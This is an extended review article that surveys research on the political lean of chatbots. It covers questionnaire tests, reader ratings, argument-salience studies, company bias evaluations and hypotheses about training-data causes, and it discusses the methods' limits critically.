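The most damaging objection is that the result may depend on the order of the answers. The prompt contained dozens of statements and asked the model to write, for each one, its own choice, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's. When the data scientist Colin Fraser swapped the two partisans, the model's "own" answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. The model may simply have been repeating its previous answer. Shuffling the questions, as Motoki and colleagues did, would not prevent that.

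Motoki's later work addressed one criticism, the use of invented partisans. According to Cosmos magazine's *ChatGPT leans left-wing, study says*, his team had GPT-4 answer as an average American and compared the results with real answers to a Pew survey. GPT-4's answers were again to the left of the respondents'. However, the correlations from 2023 still depend on the disputed prompt and are weak evidence by themselves.

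### More models, more tests

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) avoids the problem that Fraser found by asking each question in a new conversation. Between December 2023 and January 2024, 24 chat models, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Grok, each took 11 political orientation tests ten times each. A program wrapped every question in randomly chosen neutral phrases, and GPT-3.5 sorted the replies into the permitted answers. In a sample, its sorting matched Rozado's own in 93% of cases.

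The models averaged −3.7 on the Political Compass's economic scale and −4.2 on its social scale. An American quiz that compares users with parties put the models closer to the Democrats and Greens than to the Republicans and Libertarians. Its British edition put them closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as centrist. Rozado could not explain why. Since the same models took all the tests within two months, the difference must come from the test's questions or scoring. Judging a model's political position from a single orientation test is therefore risky.

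The results also depend on pressing the models to answer, so they show which positions models take when they have to choose one, not how often they volunteer an opinion. On average, 11% of replies were unusable. For GPT-4 the figure was 33%, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. After an unusable reply, the program asked again, up to ten times.

Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the political centre, but so did a simulated respondent that picked answers at random. About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable. When GPT-3.5 did assign an answer to a reply, that answer matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time. He called the result inconclusive. Chatbots might acquire their political lean after pretraining, or base models might already have one but answer too incoherently for a questionnaire to detect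 it.

His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again found base models near the centre on orientation tests, but three other methods showed a very mild lean to the left. This makes it less likely that base models are neutral. An earlier study by Feng and colleagues placed a mixture of mostly older models in many parts of the political compass.

### Answers that survive rewording

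In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) counted only answers that stayed consistent when a statement was reworded, because a model that agrees both that a country should build nuclear plants and that it should not shows no political view in either answer. They collected 239 European statements, which Ceron and Nikolaev's later work on training data also used. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They also swapped the order of the answer options and sampled 30 replies to every prompt.

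The test covered six chat models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. All of them did fairly well with paraphrases but badly with negations. The two smallest were no better than chance at reversing their answer when a statement was negated. Llama 2 70B, the largest, was as consistent as human volunteers on paraphrases but much less consistent on negations. Base models gave no reliable answers, so the researchers left them out.

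The reliable answers still leaned left. Left-wing and centrist parties agree with these statements more often than right-wing parties do, so the researchers analyzed the statements the models accepted separately from those they rejected. When Llama 2 70B rejected a statement, its answer matched left-leaning parties about four times as often as right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues concluded that only models with at least 20 billion parameters could reliably be called left-leaning. The small models also matched left-leaning parties more often, but gave few consistent answers on most policy areas.

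The larger models' answers combined left-wing positions with some usually held by the right. Answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B clearly favoured a bigger welfare state and liberal social policies, and supported environmental protection. They also supported law-and-order measures and, more moderately, free-market policies and restraint in public spending. They showed no clear position on migration.

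### Larger and newer models

For Germany's 2025 election, Exler and colleagues gave the Wahl-O-Mat to seven models with public weights, in German and English. All seven leaned left, and the larger models leaned further. The researchers gave each party in parliament a position based on the seating order: −1 for The Left, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. For each model, they averaged these positions, weighting each party by its match score with the model. The average was 9% of the way from the centre to the left edge for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for the two with 70 billion.

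These percentages are hard to interpret by themselves. If seats are proportional to match scores, a model that matched the three left-wing parties at 70% and the other two at 40% would score only about 16%. The Greens count as the exact centre, so a model that agreed only with them would score as perfectly neutral. The comparison between model sizes is more useful, although it is based on only seven models, and the two largest are both from the Llama family.

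Another method produced a similar result. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person. The name should make no difference, but the models rated left-wing and centrist politicians more favourably than right-wing and far-right ones. The gap was wider in the large versions of Llama and Qwen than in the small ones.

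Larger models may have stronger leanings, or they may only express the same leanings more consistently. Small models contradict themselves more, and random answers pull a score toward the centre. Elbouanani and colleagues found that larger models' judgments also varied less across languages, which fits either explanation.

Newer models still lean left. *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (2025) reports that models matched left-wing parties at over 75% on the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, centre-right parties at under 50% and right-wing parties at about 30%. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a test by the company Promptfoo that used 2,500 political statements. All the leading models of 2025 scored left of centre in that test, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

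A model's usual position also differs from the range of positions it will argue for. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measured both in 27 models. Each model wrote a short essay on every compass statement, and GPT-3.5 judged how far the essay agreed with the statement. The models then repeated the task in eight extreme roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian, and the researchers calculated how much of the compass the resulting positions covered. The table shows some of the results.

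| Model | Economic position | Social position | Share of the compass covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.0 | −6.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 63% |
| Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 2% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned clearly left and libertarian by default but would argue for the widest range of positions. DeepSeek-R1 started near the centre and hardly moved, whatever role it was given. Few models would argue for right-wing libertarian or strongly authoritarian positions. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that later models from most companies leaned further left than earlier ones, though the change was not steady. GPT-4o was almost at the economic centre, while GPT-3.5 Turbo before it and GPT-5-mini after it were well to the left.

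Some of the central positions may come from neutral or refused essays. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same default position, 0.4 and 2.4, which seems more likely to come from such essays than from identical politics. DeepSeek-R1's position was also very different when Löhr and colleagues made it agree or disagree with each compass statement, so that it could not stay neutral. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored −0.92 on economic issues and −0.77 on social ones, among the strongest left-libertarian scores of the eight models they tested.

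### Whether Grok differs

Elon Musk's company xAI has said it wants its chatbot Grok to be less "woke" than its competitors, but this made little visible difference to Grok's answers on the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat. For *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025) asked Grok-3-mini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek each question 100 times. They counted only identical answers as matches, so their figures are lower than the Wahl-O-Mat's own. In English, Grok matched the Greens on 66% of statements, the SPD on 63%, the CDU/CSU on 37% and the AfD on 11%. Its match with the Greens was higher than ChatGPT's (58%) or DeepSeek's (39%).

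Grok does seem different in conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a panel of three language models to classify chatbots' replies in real political conversations. Grok was moderate overall, but only because its conservative replies on security and national strength offset its liberal ones on social justice. The other models had no such split, and their replies on subjects such as racial equality and environmental policy were almost all liberal. Stray and colleagues similarly found that Grok's default replies, unlike those of its main competitors, did not get more approval from liberals than from conservatives.

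The two results can both be true. The Wahl-O-Mat reduces Grok's answers on 38 German issues to a party match, while the conversations covered other subjects and allowed longer replies. The studies may also have used different versions of Grok. Neither study shows that Grok is neutral or consistently right-wing.

### Social and economic questions

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots are more left-wing on social questions than on economic ones, as researchers often describe them. In Rozado's compass results, the social lean was slightly larger than the economic one. Löhr and colleagues found the reverse in all eight models they tested. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, the economic score was −0.81 and the social score −0.43. Löhr's team used their own scoring in place of the compass's unpublished one, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

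Part of the problem is that the categories are too broad. "Social" can include both minority rights and policing, and the larger models that Ceron and colleagues tested were liberal on the first and fairly strict on the second. One of Rozado's tests found no significant lean between libertarian and authoritarian, but a clear liberal lean on a separate scale for cultural disputes. "Economic" is also broad. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), which compared ChatGPT with respondents to a European survey, found a larger left-wing lean on inequality, civil rights and the environment than on the size of government.

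The studies differ most on migration. Kurtulus and Kruspe describe a study by Yang and colleagues of 43 models, 76% of which preferred the Democratic candidates in the 2024 US presidential race. The models leaned left most strongly on highly polarised topics, including immigration and abortion. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent position on migration in responses to the European statements. ChatGPT's answers to the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat were also mixed. ChatGPT supported letting recognised refugees keep the right to bring their families to Germany, but also supported limiting asylum to people facing political persecution.

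## Does the lean found by questionnaires appear in ordinary use?

People ask chatbots to explain a tariff, draft a speech or compare two candidates, and they rarely dictate the form of the answer. They hardly ever ask a chatbot to mark a political statement "agree" or "strongly disagree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Paul Röttger and colleagues based their objection to questionnaire studies on this difference. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four permitted answers every time. Only three had checked whether the results held when anything about the prompt changed.

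### Changing the prompt

Röttger and colleagues put the test's 62 statements to as many as ten chat models, all released in 2023, and changed one feature of the prompt at a time.

The researchers first listed the four options without telling the model to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never chose, and the fourth chose once. The most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, chose 76% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that contained no choice. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. Another 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 gave arguments for one side only. A questionnaire cannot record any of these replies, including the 22 one-sided ones, which carry a political slant.

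The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions to choose. The strongest warned that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die unless the model chose. GPT-4 still almost never chose, while GPT-3.5 chose at least 81% of the time. The Llama 2 models chose under the mild instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats. A study that forces answers from several models may therefore be comparing how they respond to pressure as well as which positions they favour.

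Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and a Mistral model to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

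Finally, the researchers asked the same two models to write a piece, such as a blog post or an opinion article, taking a clear stance on each statement. Based on the stance that most prompt wordings produced, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements went to the right. But every one of these switches went from agreement to disagreement. The models may have tended to agree when they saw a list of options and to disagree when they wrote an essay, in which case the shift to the right reflects how the test statements were worded more than it reflects politics.

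Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should limit their claims to the setting they tested. Defenders of the questionnaires reply that the direction of the lean is stable even if the exact score is not. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on most orientation tests. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%. These replies are evidence against the charge that the compass gives random results, but they do not show that a model's answers to general statements predict its answers to other kinds of political question.

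### A questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler tested that prediction in Switzerland, where citizens vote several times a year on specific laws. The first test used Smartvote, a voting advice application with 75 policy questions, such as whether the country should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put the questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

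On a map built from the politicians' answers, all 66 models fell close together, to the left of the parliament's average position. They typically agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the nationalist Swiss People's Party. Models from China fell in the same region as models from the West. But the lean was moderate, since the parties nearest to the models on the map were the Green Liberals and the Centre.

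The second test used 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received the summary from the official voters' booklet and had to answer yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models to analyse. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

The eight models' lean to the left on the Smartvote questionnaire disappeared on the referenda. They had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre on Smartvote, but they agreed with the Centre 22 points more on the referenda. Five models were closest to the Centre on the referenda, while Claude was closest to the Green Liberals on both tests. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

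A tendency to reject proposals for change explains part of this result. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes vote was progressive and 94% of those where it was conservative. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects most proposals agrees with them less often, even if it has no conservative lean.

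Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised the results. Their training text probably included news reports of the votes, and GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48. Barmettler compared each model's accuracy on votes held before and after its release and found no significant drop, but for some models only eight votes came after the release. Barmettler also argues that memorised results could not have moved the models toward the centre, since the results do not determine which party a model agrees with. But memorisation could have had that effect if the centre parties were on the winning side more often than the left.

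Language also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the votes, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian.

Barmettler's results do not fit the idea that one set of convictions lies behind all of a model's answers, as a voter's convictions are supposed to lie behind both a questionnaire and a ballot paper. Röttger and colleagues had suggested a looser pattern. Their models took the same side on some statements however the researchers asked, while on others each new prompt was more like a draw from a range of opinions. On that view, "left of the Swiss parliament on Smartvote, in German, when made to choose" describes a real regularity, but calling a model "left-wing" without those conditions goes beyond what anyone has measured.

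Like the questionnaire, Barmettler's referendum test required a one-word answer, so it is no closer to ordinary use. To find out what users see, researchers need tests that let the model write freely.

### How readers rate free answers

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, in wording meant to resemble what users type. They then showed pairs of replies, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of the replies' slant. Respondents rated nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. One widely used model was rated left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

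The perceived slant varied by question. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, but the lean was less uniform on the other 12. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives the example of whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Readers rated the answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as well to the left, Gemini's as neutral, and the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly far to the right.

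Westwood and colleagues think it unlikely that respondents mistook accurate information for bias, because most of their topics are questions of value that facts cannot settle and because supporters of both parties saw a slant. In a later round with models released by late summer 2025, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models. Supporters of both parties rated replies they considered unslanted higher in quality than replies that slanted their own way.

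The ranking of models was less stable. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents in the original study considered OpenAI's models the most slanted and Gemini the most neutral. In the later round, Gemini was still close to neutral, but Grok had become the most left-slanted, despite Elon Musk's campaign against "woke" AI.

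In mid-2026 the Washington Post classified chatbот answers by the arguments they contained instead of by readers' impressions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and just one answer gave only right-leaning ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave purely left-leaning answers 12 times as often as purely right-leaning ones. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested and took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, but more of its one-sided answers leaned left than right.

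The Decoder objects that "left" and "right" may be too simple as categories, because the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus. The classification also misses any bias subtler than omission. An answer that gives one argument for each side counts as balanced even if it develops the first at length and dismisses the second in a clause.

### Emphasis and pressure

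Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, measured that subtler kind of slant. They took a professional debater's public collection of 243 arguments for and against 28 proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. They turned each proposal into a neutral question and asked eight models to answer it at several lengths, from 50 words to no limit. Another language model marked which of the 243 arguments appeared in the 6,645 replies and how many words each received. The researchers treated an argument as a priority if it still appeared in the shortest replies.

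Every model gave more priority and space to libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, and to left-wing economic arguments than to right-wing ones. These differences were larger than the slight imbalance in the collection would produce. Counting only whether an argument appeared gave the same result, except that Grok 4 showed no left-wing lean on economic issues. On social topics, 62.5% of replies opened with a libertarian argument, and on economic topics, 57.3% opened with a left-wing one.

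The figures for openings may partly reflect how the questions were phrased, because a reply to "Should we abolish capital punishment?" naturally begins with reasons to abolish it. Phrasing explains less well how often models went on to reject the argument they opened with, which on social topics was 9.6% of the time when the argument was authoritarian and 2.0% when it was libertarian. The economic results rest on only 9 of the 28 topics. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also did not judge whether the favoured arguments were better, so some of the imbalance could reflect the quality of the arguments.

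Longer conversations can also lead a model away from a neutral first answer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played situations, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. Each situation had four stages, with conflicting loyalties, a deadline and finally a sacrifice to justify. Three language models scored the replies for liberal and conservative values and for how firmly they took a side. One of the three was a version of Claude, which was also among the models tested. Firmness, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaged 3.1 in replies to a plain political question and 4.5 during the role-play.

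Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between situations that the difference from zero could be due to chance. All of these scores are too far to the left, because the judges gave 15.5 instead of zero to a deliberately balanced reply that Khetan and Khetan included as a check. Subtracting 15.5 leaves the seven models leaning left by roughly 9 to 23 points and Grok leaning right by about 23.

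In other settings, the models' stances do not follow a left-right divide. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models respond to 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries, both by choosing a label and by writing a reply. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians of either bloc and to oppose those of Russia's ruling party. The study dropped every post on which the formats gave conflicting stances, so its results cover only stances that did not change with the format.

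### Answers in users' own accounts

All these tests sent prompts to a model with no information about the person asking, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) reports an audit by the Princeton centre that compared answers with and without this memory. In the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered where candidates stood, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom a voter worried about the cost of living should choose. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats)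 to 3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told whether memory had been on.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers first measured how far two answers without memory differed. Answers with and without memory differed by slightly more, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift that chance would produce less than one time in 20. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources.

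The analysis is preliminary, and the audit measures only the effect of memory. If ChatGPT slanted every user's answers to the left by the same amount, that slant would cancel out when the researchers compared a person's answers with and without memory. The audit therefore cannot confirm or refute the general lean that other tests found. It does suggest that testing a model without a user's history misses a small effect. Personalisation also means that a chatbot may not have a single lean, because two people who vote differently may get slightly different accounts of the same candidates.

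### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Both companies measure equal treatment, not agreement with the public. A model could therefore choose the left-wing option on every questionnaire statement and still score high on their tests by writing equally good speeches for both parties.

OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. A language model graded the replies on OpenAI's five forms of bias. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. The GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors.

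OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show any sign of political bias. That is a share of all replies, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, for instance, a rate of 0.01% of all replies would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased.

Anthropic's November 2025 test is larger, with 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* from Stephen's Lighthouse. It measures even-handedness, how often a model acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 94% and 95% for the Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

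The grader was a Claude model. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but did not do what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such a reply counts as unequal treatment.

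Hall objects to companies evaluating their own models for political bias. A biased model may be unable to detect its own bias, and Hall's research with Westwood and Grimmer found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The public also has little reason to trust a company's assessment of its own product, even if that assessment is correct.

An outside test gave much lower marks. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked for praise and criticism of each. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but it declined the same request about Islam and offered a more limited critique that distinguished extremists from ordinary believers.

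GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.3 25% on a scale where 100% means the two replies in every pair had matching rhetoric. The three models scored between 71% and 76% on a second measure, which rated how fully they had helped. Phan and colleagues call this measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages the helpfulness of all replies, so a model that was equally unhelpful to both sides would also score low.

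These scores do not contradict the companies' figures. Anthropic's test mainly measures whether both sides get work of the same quality, while Phan and colleagues looked for differences in caveats, blame and tone. A model can write two essays of the same quality and still hedge only one of them. Their rhetoric score measures how unequal two replies are, not which side benefits, so by itself it is not evidence of a lean to the left.

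### What survives a change of method

The general direction of the lean also appears in ordinary use. Questionnaires, ratings by American readers, the Washington Post's count of arguments and the measurements of emphasis all place most models left of centre. Some of these methods used language models to grade the answers, and the graders may share the lean they are supposed to detect, but the human ratings point the same way. The Swiss referenda are the main exception. They suggest that the lean is clearest on questions about general aims and may disappear on questions about adopting a particular law.

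The differences between models are much less consistent across tests. The next table compares three of the tests that let models write freely. A higher number means a stronger lean to the left, but each column uses its own scale.

| Model family | Washington Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Khetan and Khetan: average value score | Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan: extra space for left-wing economic arguments |
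|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 29 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 37 | not tested |
| Claude | 43% | 25 | 0.19 |
| Grok | 40% | −8 | 0.10 |
| Gemini | 7% | 28 | 0.31 |

A model's rank on one test doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. Gemini is by far the most balanced in the first column but close to GPT in the other two. It seems to mention both sides reliably while giving one of them more space. Grok leans left the least in two columns and second least in the other, yet American readers in 2025 rated it the most left-slanted of the major models. The tests used different versions of each model, so some of these reversals may be real changes between releases.

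Precise positions, such as a score on the compass, a percentage match with a party or a stance on one statement, are unreliable too, because they can change when a verb in the prompt changes or, in some models, when the language does. Telling a model to be neutral also reduces the slant that readers see, so the lean is a model's default, not a limit on what it can do.

The models' shared lean is harder to explain than the differences between them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies compete, write different rules for their chatbots and hire different people to judge replies. Yet their models lean the same way on most of these tests, and even the chatbot that Gab tried to make conservative usually argued from the left when it took a side.

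## Why did researchers start looking for the cause in training data?

Models from rival companies lean the same way politically, but comparing their answers with people's opinions cannot explain why. If a model's answers resemble those of university-educated liberals, for example, the comparison cannot show whether such people wrote the web pages it was trained on, the example dialogues or the company's rules. Ceron and colleagues argue that research on outputs alone "cannot identify or quantify sources" of a model's political opinions.

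Comparing a base model with its chat version can at best show which stage of training introduced a political lean. Each stage has several components, any of which could be the source.

### Seven possible causes

The causes in this table could all operate at once, but they do not predict quite the same things.

| Possible cause | Where the lean should appear | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
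| Who writes on the web | In base models, whoever collected the corpus | Text by other writers |
| How developers filter text | In models trained on filtered pages, more than in models trained on the raw web | A different filter on the same pages |
| Example dialogues | After the model trains on the dialogues | Dialogues with other stances |
| Who judges the answers | After the model trains on the judgments | Judges with other politics |
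| Company rules | Mostly on topics that the rules cover, and differently at each company | New rules |
| Copying from other models | In models trained on a chatbot's output, along with that chatbot's other habits | Removing the copied text |
| Factual accuracy | On questions that evidence can settle, more than on questions of value | Little, short of making the model less accurate |

People who choose to write about politics online may not resemble voters as a whole. Xu and colleagues cite research that found online content over-represented particular viewpoints. Training data can therefore lean politically even if nobody at the company made a political choice. Filtering could strengthen or weaken that lean. For instance, a filter that selects long, well-explained text would favour whichever side writes more of it.

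Example dialogues give the model replies to imitate, while judges can only choose among the replies they are shown. If earlier training has made right-leaning replies rare, even a conservative judge will seldom have one to choose.

Company rules are a poor explanation for the political lean that the models share, because companies write different rules and several ask for neutrality. But a rule with no political purpose might still have a political effect. For example, an instruction never to demean a group could make a model treat arguments for strict immigration laws more cautiously than arguments against them.

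Copying would explain the similarity better. Developers often use an existing chatbot's replies as example dialogues, or use a chatbot as the judge, so one company's early choices could spread to its competitors. Chatbot text also ends up on web pages, and from there in later corpora. But copying can only spread a political lean, so something else must have caused the original one. Ceron and colleagues also found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the Pile, a corpus completed in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and copying can't explain that imbalance.

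Training for accuracy is the most awkward of the possible causes. On some disputes, one side's usual position conflicts with the evidence, so a model trained to be accurate would side with the other. Almost everyone wants models to be accurate, and a developer could remove this part of the lean only by making the model less accurate.

### Training for truth

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between truthfulness and political bias in reward models, the programs that score a chat model's replies during reinforcement learning. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in length and style. On this test, a reward model leans left if it scores the left-leaning statements higher on average.

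The researchers began with three public reward models that other groups had trained on people's preferences between replies. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further, though the models also differed in training data and method. The lean could have come from the people who compared the replies, if they leaned left themselves, or from the base models the reward models were built on.

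Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models on truth instead of preference. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, and used four collections of true and false statements. One consisted of claims based on Wikipedia, another of science questions, and a third of questions designed to draw out falsehoods. The fourth held 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods that language models had written. Each reward model learned to score true statements above false ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model also scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones.

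Political content in the collections does not explain this lean. The researchers found such content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Style was another possible explanation, since a reward model might confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both contained more words such as "not". To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler program that used only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, where style may well be the explanation, but not on the other three collections.

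The results by topic fit the accuracy explanation poorly. If facts were responsible, the lean should be largest where the evidence most clearly favours one side, as on climate change. The gap on each topic is the sum of the general effect and that topic's effect in the researchers' regression. The truth-trained models preferred the left-leaning statements by only 0.07 points of reward on climate change, but by 0.23 on labour unions. They preferred the right-leaning statements by 0.03 on taxation and by 0.15 on the death penalty, though science questions cannot settle whether the state should execute murderers. The models trained on human preferences leaned furthest left on climate change. However, the researchers removed 35 climate questions from the science collection when they removed political content, which may have weakened the effect on that topic.

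The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of training for truth. Every truth-trained model started as a Pythia base model, which had already learned from the Pile. Training on facts may have brought out an existing association, perhaps between the wording of reliable sources and left-wing positions. To rule this out, researchers would have to train the same base models toward an unrelated goal, such as brevity, and check whether those models leaned left less. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for other goals. They also acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have biased the political statements, for example by writing the left-leaning ones better. The experiment also tested reward models, which are only one part of the process that produces a chatbot.

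If the association was already in Pythia, it came from the pretraining corpus, which is where other arguments also pointed.

### The case for the corpus

Chatbots from different companies share a political lean, which suggests a shared input, and these companies all train on text from the web. Some open models even share specific datasets. According to Ceron and colleagues, Olmo 3 has seven datasets in common with SmolLM3, seven with Marin, and two large ones with Apertus. In their study, even corpora with no datasets in common contained similar stances. But companies also share post-training practices. They may hire similar people to judge answers, reward the same polite and cautious tone, and use the same public dialogues, all of which would also make their models alike. Similarity among chat models is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Similarity among base models would be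 better evidence, but base models are harder to survey.

Size is another reason to look for the cause in the pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's corpus takes up 4.05 terabytes and its example dialogues 3 gigabytes, a ratio of about 1,350 to one. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learn mostly during pretraining and post-training mainly refines the result, unless developers deliberately aim for something else. But the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its influence. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which further training on a small, narrow dataset, such as bad medical advice or insecure computer code, led models to misbehave on unrelated subjects. A few gigabytes of dialogues could therefore plausibly change a model's politics.

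Researchers also had a precedent in work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, and researchers can measure which words lie close together. Embeddings turned out to carry associations about race and gender. In a 2017 analysis of embeddings in *Science*, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who later criticised the ChatGPT study by Motoki and colleagues, concluded that text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019). *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes another group's finding that popular embeddings related "man" to "computer programmer" much as they related "woman" to "homemaker".

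The precedent from word embeddings is weaker than it looks. Embeddings have no post-training, so the corpus was the obvious place to look for the source of a stereotype. A chat model's bias could also come from post-training, in which people write example dialogues and judge the model's replies.

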